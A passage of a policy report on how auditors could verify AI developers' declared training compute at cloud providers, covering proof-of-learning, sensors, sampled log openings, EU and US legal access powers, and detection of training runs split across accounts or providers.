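Shavit reports that researchers have constructed false transcripts that pass the original proof-of-learning test, and describes the existing methods as rules of thumb without proven guarantees. A developer under audit would also be a more capable opponent than the method's inventors had in mind, because it knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on a false one than the original run cost.

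Shavit suggests several defences. The developer could commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it cannot yet know the results. It could be required to start every model from random numbers generated by a known method, so that it cannot present one long run as several short ones. The auditor could also keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Committing in advance is harder for reinforcement learning, because the model generates the training data during training.

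None of these proposals gives the full overhead of such a check for a frontier model. Shavit lists pauses for saving, storage and repeated training as continuing sources of overhead, and thinks they would grow in proportion to the compute under audit. An overhead of 1% would be much easier for developers to accept than one of 20%.

The invented run gives an idea of the trade-off. Suppose each checkpoint takes 5 terabytes and the auditor re-runs 59 random segments, the number that gives a 95% chance of including a false one if 5% are false:

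| Time between checkpoints | Storage | Share of training to re-run | Time on 500 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 7 petabytes | 4.2% | 79 days |
| Ten minutes | 42 petabytes | 0.7% | 13 days |

The last column assumes that 500 accelerators work as efficiently as 16,000, and that the model fits on them. A smaller cluster would also divide the additions differently, creating further rounding differences. The developer would be unlikely to hand over its data and model, so Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a set of machines that both sides have checked and that have no outside connection.

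Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle let an auditor verify a training run without needing a cluster to repeat it. They let someone prove that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. A developer could publish a hash of its training data and prove that a stated training procedure, applied to those data, produced a model with a certain hash. The auditor would then check the proof.

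In 2023, Shavit judged that cryptographic methods for secure training and for proving inference were too inefficient to verify rules on large training runs. If a proof took a hundred times as much computation as the training, proving the invented run would occupy the provider's entire fleet for more than two and a half years at 40% utilisation. Proving only a few random segments would take less computation. Even a proof that took no computation would cover only the model the developer chose to declare, so the auditor would still need an account of the other chips.

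### Sensors the auditor controls

An auditor who does not trust the provider's readings can install separate sensors. Their main advantage is that neither the provider's nor the customer's software handles the data. A current probe on a power cable, like the one Kimpson used to detect undeclared work, keeps recording current regardless of what the chip's own counters show. The sensor can sign each reading with its own key and send hourly hashes to an outside witness, which would also protect the data from later changes.

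The provider can still interfere with what the sensor measures by moving a cable, adding a second power supply or running other work to change the pattern of power use. Seals, photographs and surprise visits can reveal changes to the wiring. Extra work can disguise a pattern, but it also uses power, so it would make a supposedly idle machine look even busier.

A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies the passing traffic to the auditor. On an optical cable, it can be a splitter that diverts some of the light and cannot send anything back into the network. The volume and timing of the traffic are useful even if the contents are encrypted. During the invented run, taps should show the same simultaneous interruptions as the power readings, and two models trained side by side would appear as two groups of machines whose traffic has different timing patterns.

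Network taps are especially useful for ruling out machines that took no significant part in a large training run. The eight accelerators in a machine can communicate with one another without using the network, but they need it to work with other machines. Eight H100s alone could perform only about 1.6 x 10^22 FLOP in 60 days at 40% utilisation, less than a five-hundredth of the European threshold. If taps on all of a machine's network cables recorded very little traffic for the whole period, the machine could hardly have contributed to a large run, whatever its telemetry showed. Machines that exchange a lot of data for other reasons would need a different check.

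A tap could not record all the traffic. If each of the 16,000 accelerators had its own port running at 400 gigabits per second, the traffic at full speed would come to about four billion terabytes in 60 days. The tap would have to store counts instead, or hashes of the traffic in a few randomly chosen seconds. The developer would keep the data that was hashed and produce it on request, much as in Shavit's scheme for weights. It could not recreate the data later by re-running the training, because even the smallest rounding difference would change the hash.

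O'Gara and colleagues suggest that future chips could use encrypted connections between components to help confirm which accelerators belong to the same cluster and to limit how many can join. The auditor would then depend on the chips being secure rather than on having found every cable to tap.

The auditor could put sensors on a small random sample of machines. A hidden run on 4,900 accelerators would occupy about 613 of the provider's 12,500 machines, so there is a 95% chance that at least one of 60 randomly placed sensors would be on a machine in the run. If the provider knew where the sensors were, it could use other machines for the run. To prevent this, the auditor could put identical sealed boxes on all 12,500 machines and leave most of them empty, or move the sensors without warning during the 60 days.

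## How auditors could read the records without exposing customer data

Much of the evidence that could expose a false declaration also contains other companies' business secrets. To rule out hidden training at the invented provider, the auditor has to check the records of customers who have nothing to declare, some of whom compete with one another. These records are sensitive even without the customers' code and training data, so the auditor needs a way to check them while reading as few as possible.

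### What the records reveal without code or data

| Detail in the records | What a reader could infer | Who could lose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names and bills | Who rents from whom, how much and at what price | The provider, whose competitors could approach its customers |
| Job names and file paths | The project, the dataset or a partner's name | A drug company with a folder named after an unannounced compound |
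| User names and IP addresses | Which engineers work on what, and from where | The engineers and their employer |
| Size and dates of a run | What a developer is spending and when its next model may be ready | The developer |
| Memory use and size of saved files | Roughly how many parameters a model has | The developer |
| Failures and repairs | How reliable the machines are | The provider, or a state that depends on them |

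A rival could estimate a model's size from memory readings or, more accurately, from the size of its checkpoints (saved copies of the model). A common training setup uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which covers the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer's own values. Adding up the memory readings from all the chips gives only a loose upper limit on the number of parameters, because the chips also hold intermediate results and often several copies of the model. If the invented customer's checkpoints take 5 terabytes each, at 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, the model has between 310 and 420 billion parameters. If the model is dense, a rival who also knew its training compute could calculate that it was trained on 13 to 18 trillion tokens. For a mixture of experts, the checkpoint size gives only the total number of parameters, so the same calculation would greatly underestimate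 the training data.

Heim and colleagues warn in a footnote that analysing some kinds of metadata could expose details of the customer's data itself. But they also say that providers already exchange some of these records with other companies to prevent fraud, pass some to outside vendors for marketing, and hand records over when a government makes an enforceable request.

States, too, have reasons to worry about disclosure. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, considers a hypothetical agreement between the US and China to declare large training runs. Under such an agreement, a foreign monitor checking chip inventories, connections and network traffic could also learn how quickly the other state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. A job entry that is harmless for a domestic regulator to see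 can therefore be valuable to a rival developer or a foreign intelligence service.

### Who can demand the records today

Current rules and promises mostly apply to the developer. The table separates the developer's records, such as its bills and job entries, from the provider's records of other customers.

| Rule or promise | Whom it binds | Developer's own records | Provider's records of other customers |
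|---|---|---|---|
| EU information requests and model evaluations | Developers | Yes, if needed to assess compliance | No |
| EU on-site inspections | Companies behind certain AI systems | Yes, if relevant to the system | Only if the provider is such a company |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Large developers | Yes, if reasonably necessary for the audit | No |
| California and New York laws | Developers | No, only statements | No |
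| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Depends on the auditor's terms | Depends on the auditor's terms |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, voluntarily | Depends on the evaluators' terms | No |

*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance. Cloud bills and Slurm entries would plausibly qualify when the Commission needs to know whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission can send such a request only to the model's "provider", which in EU law means the developer, so the invented cloud provider would not have to answer one about its other customers.

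If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details, and took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access may include source code, weights and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model, up to everything the developer's employees can reach. Hosting normally means running the finished model, so it is unclear whether this covers the training cluster. A developer also cannot grant access it lacks, so the hypothetical customer could let officials into its own Slurm database, but not into the provider's records for the other 84,000 accelerators.

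The first information requests do not seem to have asked about compute. Mondaq lists their subjects as safety, security, outside evaluations, monitoring and copyright, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* gives a similar list. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says the Commission's AI Office sent them on 24 August, five days before the date Mondaq gives, under the title "Simple request for information". That title could mislead recipients, because elsewhere in the Act a "simple request" carries no duty to answer. Article 91 makes no such exception, and Mondaq puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

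That other part, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, contains the strongest powers in the Act. Officials can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms. These powers apply to certain AI systems, including those a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, and to the premises of the "operator" concerned. Operators include developers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not companies that only rent out machines. A developer that runs its own data centre could be an operator, and inspectors might then see the data centre's records if they were relevant to the system under investigation.

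The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls it the first US state law to require outside audits of AI models. Annual audits start on the later of 1 January 2028 and 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor assesses whether the developer follows its published safety framework and has adequate internal controls. Neither law firm mentions training compute as a subject of the audit.

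The Illinois audit also misses the developers that a compute audit would most need to find. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so a developer that falsely claimed to have stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations would presumably never hire an auditor. In the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, an earlier version of the bill, the definition of a frontier developer begins with a person who trains a model, so a company that only rents out accelerators appears to fall outside the law.

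State officials may learn less than the auditor does, because the developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. The developer has to keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see it. A developer could plausibly claim that the number of accelerators it used is a trade secret and redact it.

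California and New York require published safety frameworks and reports to state officials, but no audit. Two federal proposals would change little for the provider. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would have the government license private organisations to audit large developers.

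Voluntary promises could in principle go further than the laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is not legally enforceable. At Google, which signed it and also runs a cloud, the external auditor might get close to the fleet's records. At a company that rents machines from a cloud provider, the auditor would see only the records available to the customer.

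Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company, would be in a similar position. Anthropic committed to admitting them when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator with an employee's access could compare job entries with the company's declared figure and talk to the engineers who ran the job, but would not see what the cloud provider's other customers were doing.

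A provider's contracts and privacy policies also limit what it may voluntarily share with an auditor. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including an engineer's user name in a job entry, so the provider needs a legal basis for sharing it. A law that listed the fields a provider must keep and disclose would supply that basis. Customers would also know in advance what an auditor might see.

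### Five ways to give an auditor access

| Design | What the auditor learns | What leaks | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries from the provider | Chip-hours in each category | The fleet's size and load | The auditor trusts the provider completely |
| Assurance audit | Whether the provider follows its procedures for keeping records | A sample of records, to a firm under a confidentiality agreement | The public trusts the firm and the provider's controls |
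| Supervised reading on site | Anything in the records | Whatever the auditor reads and remembers | Customers trust the auditor |
| Queries in a trusted execution environment | Answers to approved questions | Whatever somebody can deduce from the answers | Both sides trust the chip maker, and the auditor trusts the provider's input |
| Commitments with random openings | How much of the log could be false | The opened entries | The auditor trusts the second records used for checking |

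**Summaries** are easy to produce, and a single one reveals little. The invented provider could send five numbers and a signature, and a false signature might carry a penalty. But a regular series reveals more. If the share of the fleet used for declared training rose from zero to 15% between two fortnightly reports, every competitor would know that somebody had started a run on about 15,000 accelerators.

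Assurance audits are already routine for cloud companies. In the best-known kind, SOC 2, an accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls in a report, usually for customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) illustrates the work involved. Auditors examine policies, check that managers review them at least once a year, interview staff and inspect samples of evidence. An auditor could use these methods to confirm that only a few administrators can delete job entries and that the system records each deletion.

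That is useful because a log is easier to believe when few people can alter it, but the auditor would not normally recount the chip-hours. A regulator could add the recount to the work of audit firms that already have access and confidentiality agreements. Those firms' independence would then matter more than it does now, since the company under audit usually chooses and pays them. Illinois forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

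**Supervised reading** gives the auditor the most information. Illinois law entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but lets the developer restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read the materials on its premises. These restrictions suit a safety framework of a few hundred pages better than a scheduler log. If the log had one line for each of the fleet's 144 million chip-hours, a person reading one line per second would need more than four and a half years to finish, so the auditor would have to analyse it with software on the premises. The auditor would also need the electricity company's readings and the customers' copies of their bills there to compare them with the log.

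Under the European Commission's rules, confidential records can reach people their owner did not expect to see them. A developer facing a fine has the right to see the Commission's evidence. The Commission must ordinarily show the unredacted file to a limited number of the developer's outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass it on to the developer. If the file included the invented provider's fleet records, experts working for one AI company could read about its competitors' training runs. The Commission can withhold a document when the likely harm from disclosing it outweighs its importance for the defence. Experts who take a job with the developer or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation must report it.

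**Queries in a trusted execution environment** would keep the raw log away from human readers. The provider loads the log, a program that both sides have approved analyses it there, and only the answers leave the environment. For example, the number of customers who used more than 1.4 million chip-hours would be useful to auditors and wouldn't expose customer data. Heim and colleagues expect that customers could eventually use such environments to prove facts about their jobs directly to a regulator, but say this needs more technical development.

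Questions that seem harmless on their own can together expose a customer's usage. Suppose the auditor asks for the total chip-hours of all customers, then for the total without those who signed a contract in March. If only one customer signed in March, the difference between the two answers is that customer's usage. The two sides can prevent this by fixing the list of questions beforehand, refusing any question about a small group and rounding the answers. Rounding to the nearest 100,000 chip-hours loses the auditor little precision, since 100,000 is 0.07% of the example fleet's total. These steps don't stop the provider from loading a false log, so the auditor also needs proof that the loaded log is the one the provider kept at the time.

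### Opening 299 entries out of 144 million

**Commitments with random openings** supply that proof. The provider commits to the whole log by sending out hashes of it, and later reveals only the entries that a random draw selects. On the invented fleet, the procedure has six steps:

1. Every hour, the provider writes one entry for each of its 100,000 accelerators, with the serial number, the type of use, a customer code, a job number and a long random number.
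2. It combines the hashes of these entries in a tree and sends the auditor the root.
3. After 60 days, it publishes the total chip-hours for each type of use.
4. The two sides draw 299 of the 144 million entries at random.
5. The provider opens those entries, sending each with the 17 hashes that connect it to the root for its hour.
6. The auditor compares each opened entry with a second record.

When the provider opens an entry, the proof includes the hash of the unopened entry next to it. The random number keeps that unopened entry secret. Without the random number, the auditor could work out what the entry says by hashing every likely combination of customer code and job number until one matched.

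Neither the auditor nor the provider should choose which entries are opened, because the auditor could target one developer and the provider could avoid the false entries. Each side can instead pick a secret number, send the other its hash, and then reveal the number. The two numbers together determine which entries are selected. This has to happen after the last root has left the company, because a provider that knew the selection earlier could make just those entries true. If the provider refuses to open an entry, the auditor has to count it as false. Otherwise, the provider could refuse to open the incriminating ones.

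Suppose the provider has traced most of its missing hours, leaving only 1% unexplained. A typical sample would look like this:

| Type of use | Opened entries | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Declared run | 46 | The customer's job entries, rack power |
| Other identified jobs | 206 | The customer's copy of the bill, a classifier for large customers |
| Idle time | 33 | Rack power for that hour |
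| Maintenance | 11 | Repair records |
| Unexplained | 3 | None |

If the 296 entries with an explanation all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that false and unexplained entries together make up less than about 2.6% of the fleet's chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, that share could provide 5.3 x 10^24 FLOP, about half the European threshold. This result does not depend on the published totals, and the auditor can use the sample to test them. If the provider had claimed that 1% was unexplained when the figure in its log was 5%, the sample would contain about 15 unexplained entries instead of three. The 2.6% limit would not rule out a hidden run at full 16-bit speed, for which the tolerance is only 2.0%.

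Customer codes hide names, but they would also hide the fact that two accounts have the same owner. A separate firm that checks identities could give each owner a single code, keep the list of names, and forward the auditor's questions to the right customer. The auditor would learn a name only if the customer's total exceeded 1.4 million chip-hours, the minimum needed to produce 10^25 FLOP.

By the end, the auditor has seen two entries in every million. For each, they know what a single accelerator was doing for one hour and have the second record that confirms it. They have seen no training data, file paths or user names. If half of the 206 entries for other jobs belong to large customers, and a classifier wrongly flags 3% of those, about three entries will need a closer look, perhaps at the script that started the job. The customers whose entries were flagged will lose some secrecy even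 though they did nothing wrong.

The sample also reveals more about large customers than small ones. A customer with 10,000 chip-hours has only a 2% chance of appearing in it. The declared run appears 46 times, which is enough to date its start and end to within a day or two. That does little harm to a customer who has already declared the dates, but the sample would reveal much the same about another developer's large unannounced run, perhaps one below every legal threshold.

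### The arms-control objection

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the US asked for seven. Inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. According to War on the Rocks, the two sides never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

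The essay uses this history to argue that better verification of AI agreements may not make them easier to reach. It draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that shows a state is complying can also show its rival where to strike. This problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. A training cluster falls between the two because it is a large industrial site that is hard to hide, but it may serve companies, researchers and the military at once.

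The sampling protocol reduces the amount an auditor sees, but the exposure still grows with the assurance:

| Share of false entries the audit can rule out | Entries opened | Chance of seeing a customer with 0.1% of the fleet's chip-hours | Typical error in dating a 30-day run on 10,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6% | 10 days |
| 1% | 299 | 26% | 2 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% | 5 hours |

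Giving only the week in each opened entry would help the customer, because a reader could not date a run to the day. But the auditor could no longer compare the entry with the rack's power at a particular hour, which is the best evidence that an accelerator recorded as idle was really idle. To make up for the weaker check, the auditor would need a larger sample, which would expose more customers.

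Repeated audits add to the exposure. According to the essay, even a series of aggregate reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images and data on power use, hiring and publications. AI makes such inferences easier. A state deciding what to disclose also has to consider what its rival might deduce from the stored data in ten years. Requiring the auditor to delete opened entries after the audit would help if the auditor were honest, but the inspected state could hardly verify the deletion.

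Baker and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology, and treat confidentiality as a requirement for any international verification scheme. They warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, hold back innovation and concentrate information and power with whoever runs it. Their safeguards include monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Their methods also include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which could expose a hidden run without anybody opening the fleet's logs. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are.

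The essay in War on the Rocks calls for "filterability", which means that evidence of compliance should be separable from other information and that the inspected party should be able to verify what the inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Random openings meet part of this requirement, because the auditor can read an entry only when the provider sends it, so the provider knows exactly which entries the auditor has seen. European law, by contrast, allows the Commission, when it evaluates a model, to order the developer to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's access. This protects the evaluation, since a developer that knew the test questions could prepare for them, but the developer then cannot check what the officials looked at.

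The objection is weaker inside one country, where a regulator can fine an auditor who leaks a customer's secrets and the customer can sue. The US and China have no common court with that power, so each would have to assume the other would exploit whatever it learned. A domestic audit of the invented provider could reasonably open 299 entries, or several thousand if the first sample raised doubts. For an agreement between rival states, the number would be a political decision, as it was in 1963.

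## Whether the provider or its customers are likelier to evade

An auditor has to decide whose records to check first and most carefully. Nobody can measure dishonesty in advance, so the auditor can compare what each company would gain from a false declaration, which records it could falsify, and what it would lose if caught.

Motive and exposure combine in a simple rule. If a company gains G by cheating, has a chance p of getting caught and would then lose L, cheating pays when:

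G > p x L

Suppose a developer would save $5 million by appearing to stay below California's threshold. With a 30% chance of detection, the loss from getting caught would have to exceed about $17 million to deter it. Rahman puts the penalties under California's SB 53 at up to $1 million, which would not deter this developer even if detection were certain. But a company that gets caught can also lose customers, investors and access to chips, and an established cloud company has much more of all three to lose than a new subsidiary.

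### The case against customers

Very few customers can afford a training run large enough to matter, which weakens the usual reason for suspecting them, that a large provider may have thousands and a few are probably dishonest. The invented fleet has room for at most 86 customers to each reach the European threshold in 60 days, so the auditor has few suspects to check.

Customers can also split a training run across several accounts or providers, so that each set of records shows only part of it. This works only if nobody connects the parts. An auditor might connect them through payments, or through the traffic created when the jobs pass a partly trained model or its updates to one another.

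The third argument is that a customer has little to lose, because a company set up for one run can close afterwards, and a fine would then be hard to collect. However, the people behind it presumably want to use the model. If they release it, outsiders can test it and ask how such a small declared run produced such a capable model. This objection is weaker if they use the model only internally.

### The case against providers

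A provider is better able to evade than any customer because it can write or delete most of the records that an auditor would use to check a customer. But the electricity company, the chip suppliers and the customers keep records too, which limits what the provider can falsify. A large falsification would also involve more employees, any of whom could report it.

Some providers train large models of their own, which gives them the same reason to understate compute as any other developer. A company that only rents out machines has no training compute to declare, so it does not have this reason.

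Even a provider that trains no models itself could be tempted to help a customer evade in order to keep the revenue. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the hypothetical customer's 65-day rental brings in about $51 million, and a provider that reported this customer to a regulator might lose the next contract. But a provider caught helping a customer cheat could lose its chip supply and therefore its whole business. This risk deters providers only if somebody holds them responsible. Since the European and Californian duties fall on the developer, a provider that asks no questions risks much less than one that forges records.

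### Three kinds of relationship

The same company can be a provider, a customer, or both, although both arguments rely on a fixed division between the two. The motive to understate training compute comes from developing the model, and operating the machines mainly makes understating it easier.

| | Independent customer, neutral provider | Integrated developer | Provider with a stake in its customer |
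|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a low figure | The customer | The whole company | Both companies |
| What they could falsify | The customer's own job entries and telemetry | All internal records | Both companies' records, if they cooperate |
| Who could expose them | The provider, employees | Employees, suppliers, the electricity company | Employees of both, suppliers, the electricity company |

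When an independent customer rents from a neutral provider, the customer is more likely to evade than the provider. The provider gains little from a false declaration, and its bills give the auditor an independent count of chip-hours. The customer would therefore have a better chance of avoiding detection by misstating utilisation or omitting part of the work than by lying about the number of accelerators.

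A developer that operates its own hardware has both the motive and the means to evade. Rahman and Tajdari consider such a developer harder to monitor in theory than a cloud customer because it controls all the software. They expect most disguises to work about equally well for either, since training has the same physical requirements for both. But when a developer operates its own hardware, the auditor has no bill from a second company to check.

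A provider with a financial stake in its customer may still bill accurately, but it is less independent than it looks on paper. Suppose the invented provider owned 20% of the developer, which was worth $100 billion. If a regulatory delay reduced that value by 1%, the provider would lose $200 million, about four times the rent it earns from the run. An auditor should then treat a match between the bill and the customer's job entries as weaker evidence, because both companies would benefit from the same false number.

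Investment ties between cloud providers and AI developers are common among the largest companies. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to the company they invested in. A stake affects how independent the provider's records are, though it is not evidence of cheating, and a large listed company has a lot to lose from a scandal.

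Chip makers have financial ties to developers too. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that JPMorgan listed possible changes to Nvidia's financing of AI companies among the issues for investors. JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest also estimates that Nvidia accounts for only 39% of the computing that leading developers have agreed to buy, compared with over 80% in 2023–2025, because they are turning to their own chips and other suppliers. An auditor who wants an independent count of the chips a developer designs for itself has to go to the factory that makes them.

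### Detecting runs split between accounts and providers

A dishonest customer's best option may be to make sure that no single provider sees the whole run. Compute structuring means splitting or disguising a training run so that no single record shows a reportable amount. The name comes from banking, where people break up a large transaction to avoid a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, distinguish three kinds:

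- **Sequential:** several jobs run one after another, each continuing from the model that the last one left.
- **Spread across providers:** several jobs run at the same time under different accounts or at different providers and exchange updates.
- **Masked:** one job imitates inference or non-AI work such as a weather simulation.

They consider sequential splitting the simplest and cheapest for the developer because it hardly changes the technical work. Their proposal for detecting all three rests on five assumptions:

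1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of frontier models.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and accelerator activity without reading the customer's data.
3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers may report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, using codes instead of names.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months. If evasion stretches this to three years or more, Seferis and Fist consider it safe enough, because other developers will have moved ahead.

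They describe the fourth assumption as only partly true today. The remaining obstacle is mainly political, because the US, the EU and China would have to agree on a common procedure.

The detection method has two stages. The first compares each job with limits on total compute, rate of computation and bandwidth between machines. A job counts as training if it exceeds all three or if the customer declares it as training. A job that exceeds one or two is "potentially training", and one that exceeds none is cleared. The limit on total compute has to be well below the legal threshold, because several small jobs may belong to one training run. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24.

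The second stage examines each customer's suspicious jobs together. It adds up jobs that ran one after another, then jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, then combinations of the two. If any combination exceeds the legal threshold or the limit on the rate, the customer is listed for inspection. Testing every combination would be impractical, since 40 jobs can be combined in about a trillion ways, but a provider could first add up all of a customer's jobs and clear the customer if even that total was too small.

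Seferis and Fist would set the limit on the rate of computation so low that training a frontier model below it takes at least three to four years. For a training run of 10^26 FLOP to take three years, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. For 10^25 FLOP, it would be about 270.

Suppose a developer splits a run of 1.6 x 10^25 FLOP between two providers, using 4,000 H100s at each for 60 days. Each half comes to 8.2 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. But each half also exceeds the limit on computing rate by a factor of about 15, so both providers would flag it even if nobody knew the accounts had the same owner. To stay below that limit, the developer would have to spread the run across about 30 apparently unrelated customers. Such a strict limit would also lead to more inspections of honest companies. Among the other 84,000 accelerators in the invented fleet,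 more than 300 customers could exceed it at once.

Masking is harder to judge. Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity to a job but cannot reduce the compute, rate or bandwidth that the training needs. Their argument is convincing for total compute but less so for bandwidth, because newer training methods need much less communication. Low bandwidth alone would not clear a large job, since exceeding any one limit is enough to raise suspicion. An inspector would still have to find out what the job was. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training from the provider.

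Seferis and Fist identify one clear failure, in which separate jobs train parts of a model with almost no communication and combine them at the end, so nothing in the network traffic links the jobs. The problem would be worse if each job could also be small. They thought this unlikely to work for frontier models, because the experiments they cite used only four groups of eight H100s and models of up to a billion parameters. Later evidence weakens that view. According to Rahman, a project called Covenant-72B has trained a model with 72.7 billion parameters over the internet, using 4.8 x 10^23 FLOP, though that is only about a twentieth of the European threshold.

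The method also needs regular updates. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by about two-thirds each year, so a limit that covers dangerous models now could fail to cover equally capable ones later.

This argument rests on assumptions, and Seferis and Fist did not test the algorithms on records from a real provider. Their numbered list omits the most important assumption, that providers are honest and share what they know. Every input comes from a provider, and an integrated developer would be running the algorithms on its own records. If a provider leaves out a job, reports half its accelerators or gives two related customers different codes, the algorithms can return "benign" even when they work correctly.

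### Identifying the customer

Even an honest provider can combine a customer's jobs across accounts only if it knows that the accounts belong to the same customer. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have helped with foreign customers. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify these customers' identities and report large AI training runs, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a summary based on a March 2025 copy, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. By then President Trump had rescinded the AI executive order that the rule was partly meant to implement.

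In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) propose identity checks for customers above a compute threshold. To catch customers who split their work across providers, they also propose that providers share information about customers approaching the threshold. Competitors may be reluctant to exchange customer lists, and antitrust law may limit what they can share. Heim and Egan therefore suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that compares two lists and reveals only the entries on both. A provider would learn that its near-threshold customer was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, but would learn nothing about the other company's remaining customers. The method finds a match only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers, so they still have to trace subsidiaries to their owner.

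A newer American export rule, from November 2026, covers data centres anywhere in the world that give companies from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. It also restricts chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether those customers have owners in the listed countries. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. Operators that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

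The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak rate multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. That is about 760 H100s, in one data centre or several linked ones. At 40% utilisation, they would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the rule covers runs much smaller than the invented one. But it depends on who the customer is, and a developer with no such owners could split its work among several subsidiaries without triggering it.

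Its legal basis is also uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that issued the rule, had earlier advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would grant that authority (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November.

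### Restricted companies that rented chips abroad

The best-documented attempts to get around computing rules concern export controls. From 2022, the US restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries, and chip imports rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where new data centres served them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its rules have prohibited this since 2023. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) predicts that this position will surprise many companies. The rentals show that customers will go to another country for compute they cannot buy at home. They are weaker evidence that customers will break rules, since many apparently believed that renting was legal.

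Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, is the most prominent case. The Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that it supplies Chinese companies with computing power from Southeast Asia and that US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the company is under criminal investigation and says its business is lawful. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The authorities have not proved the allegations in court.

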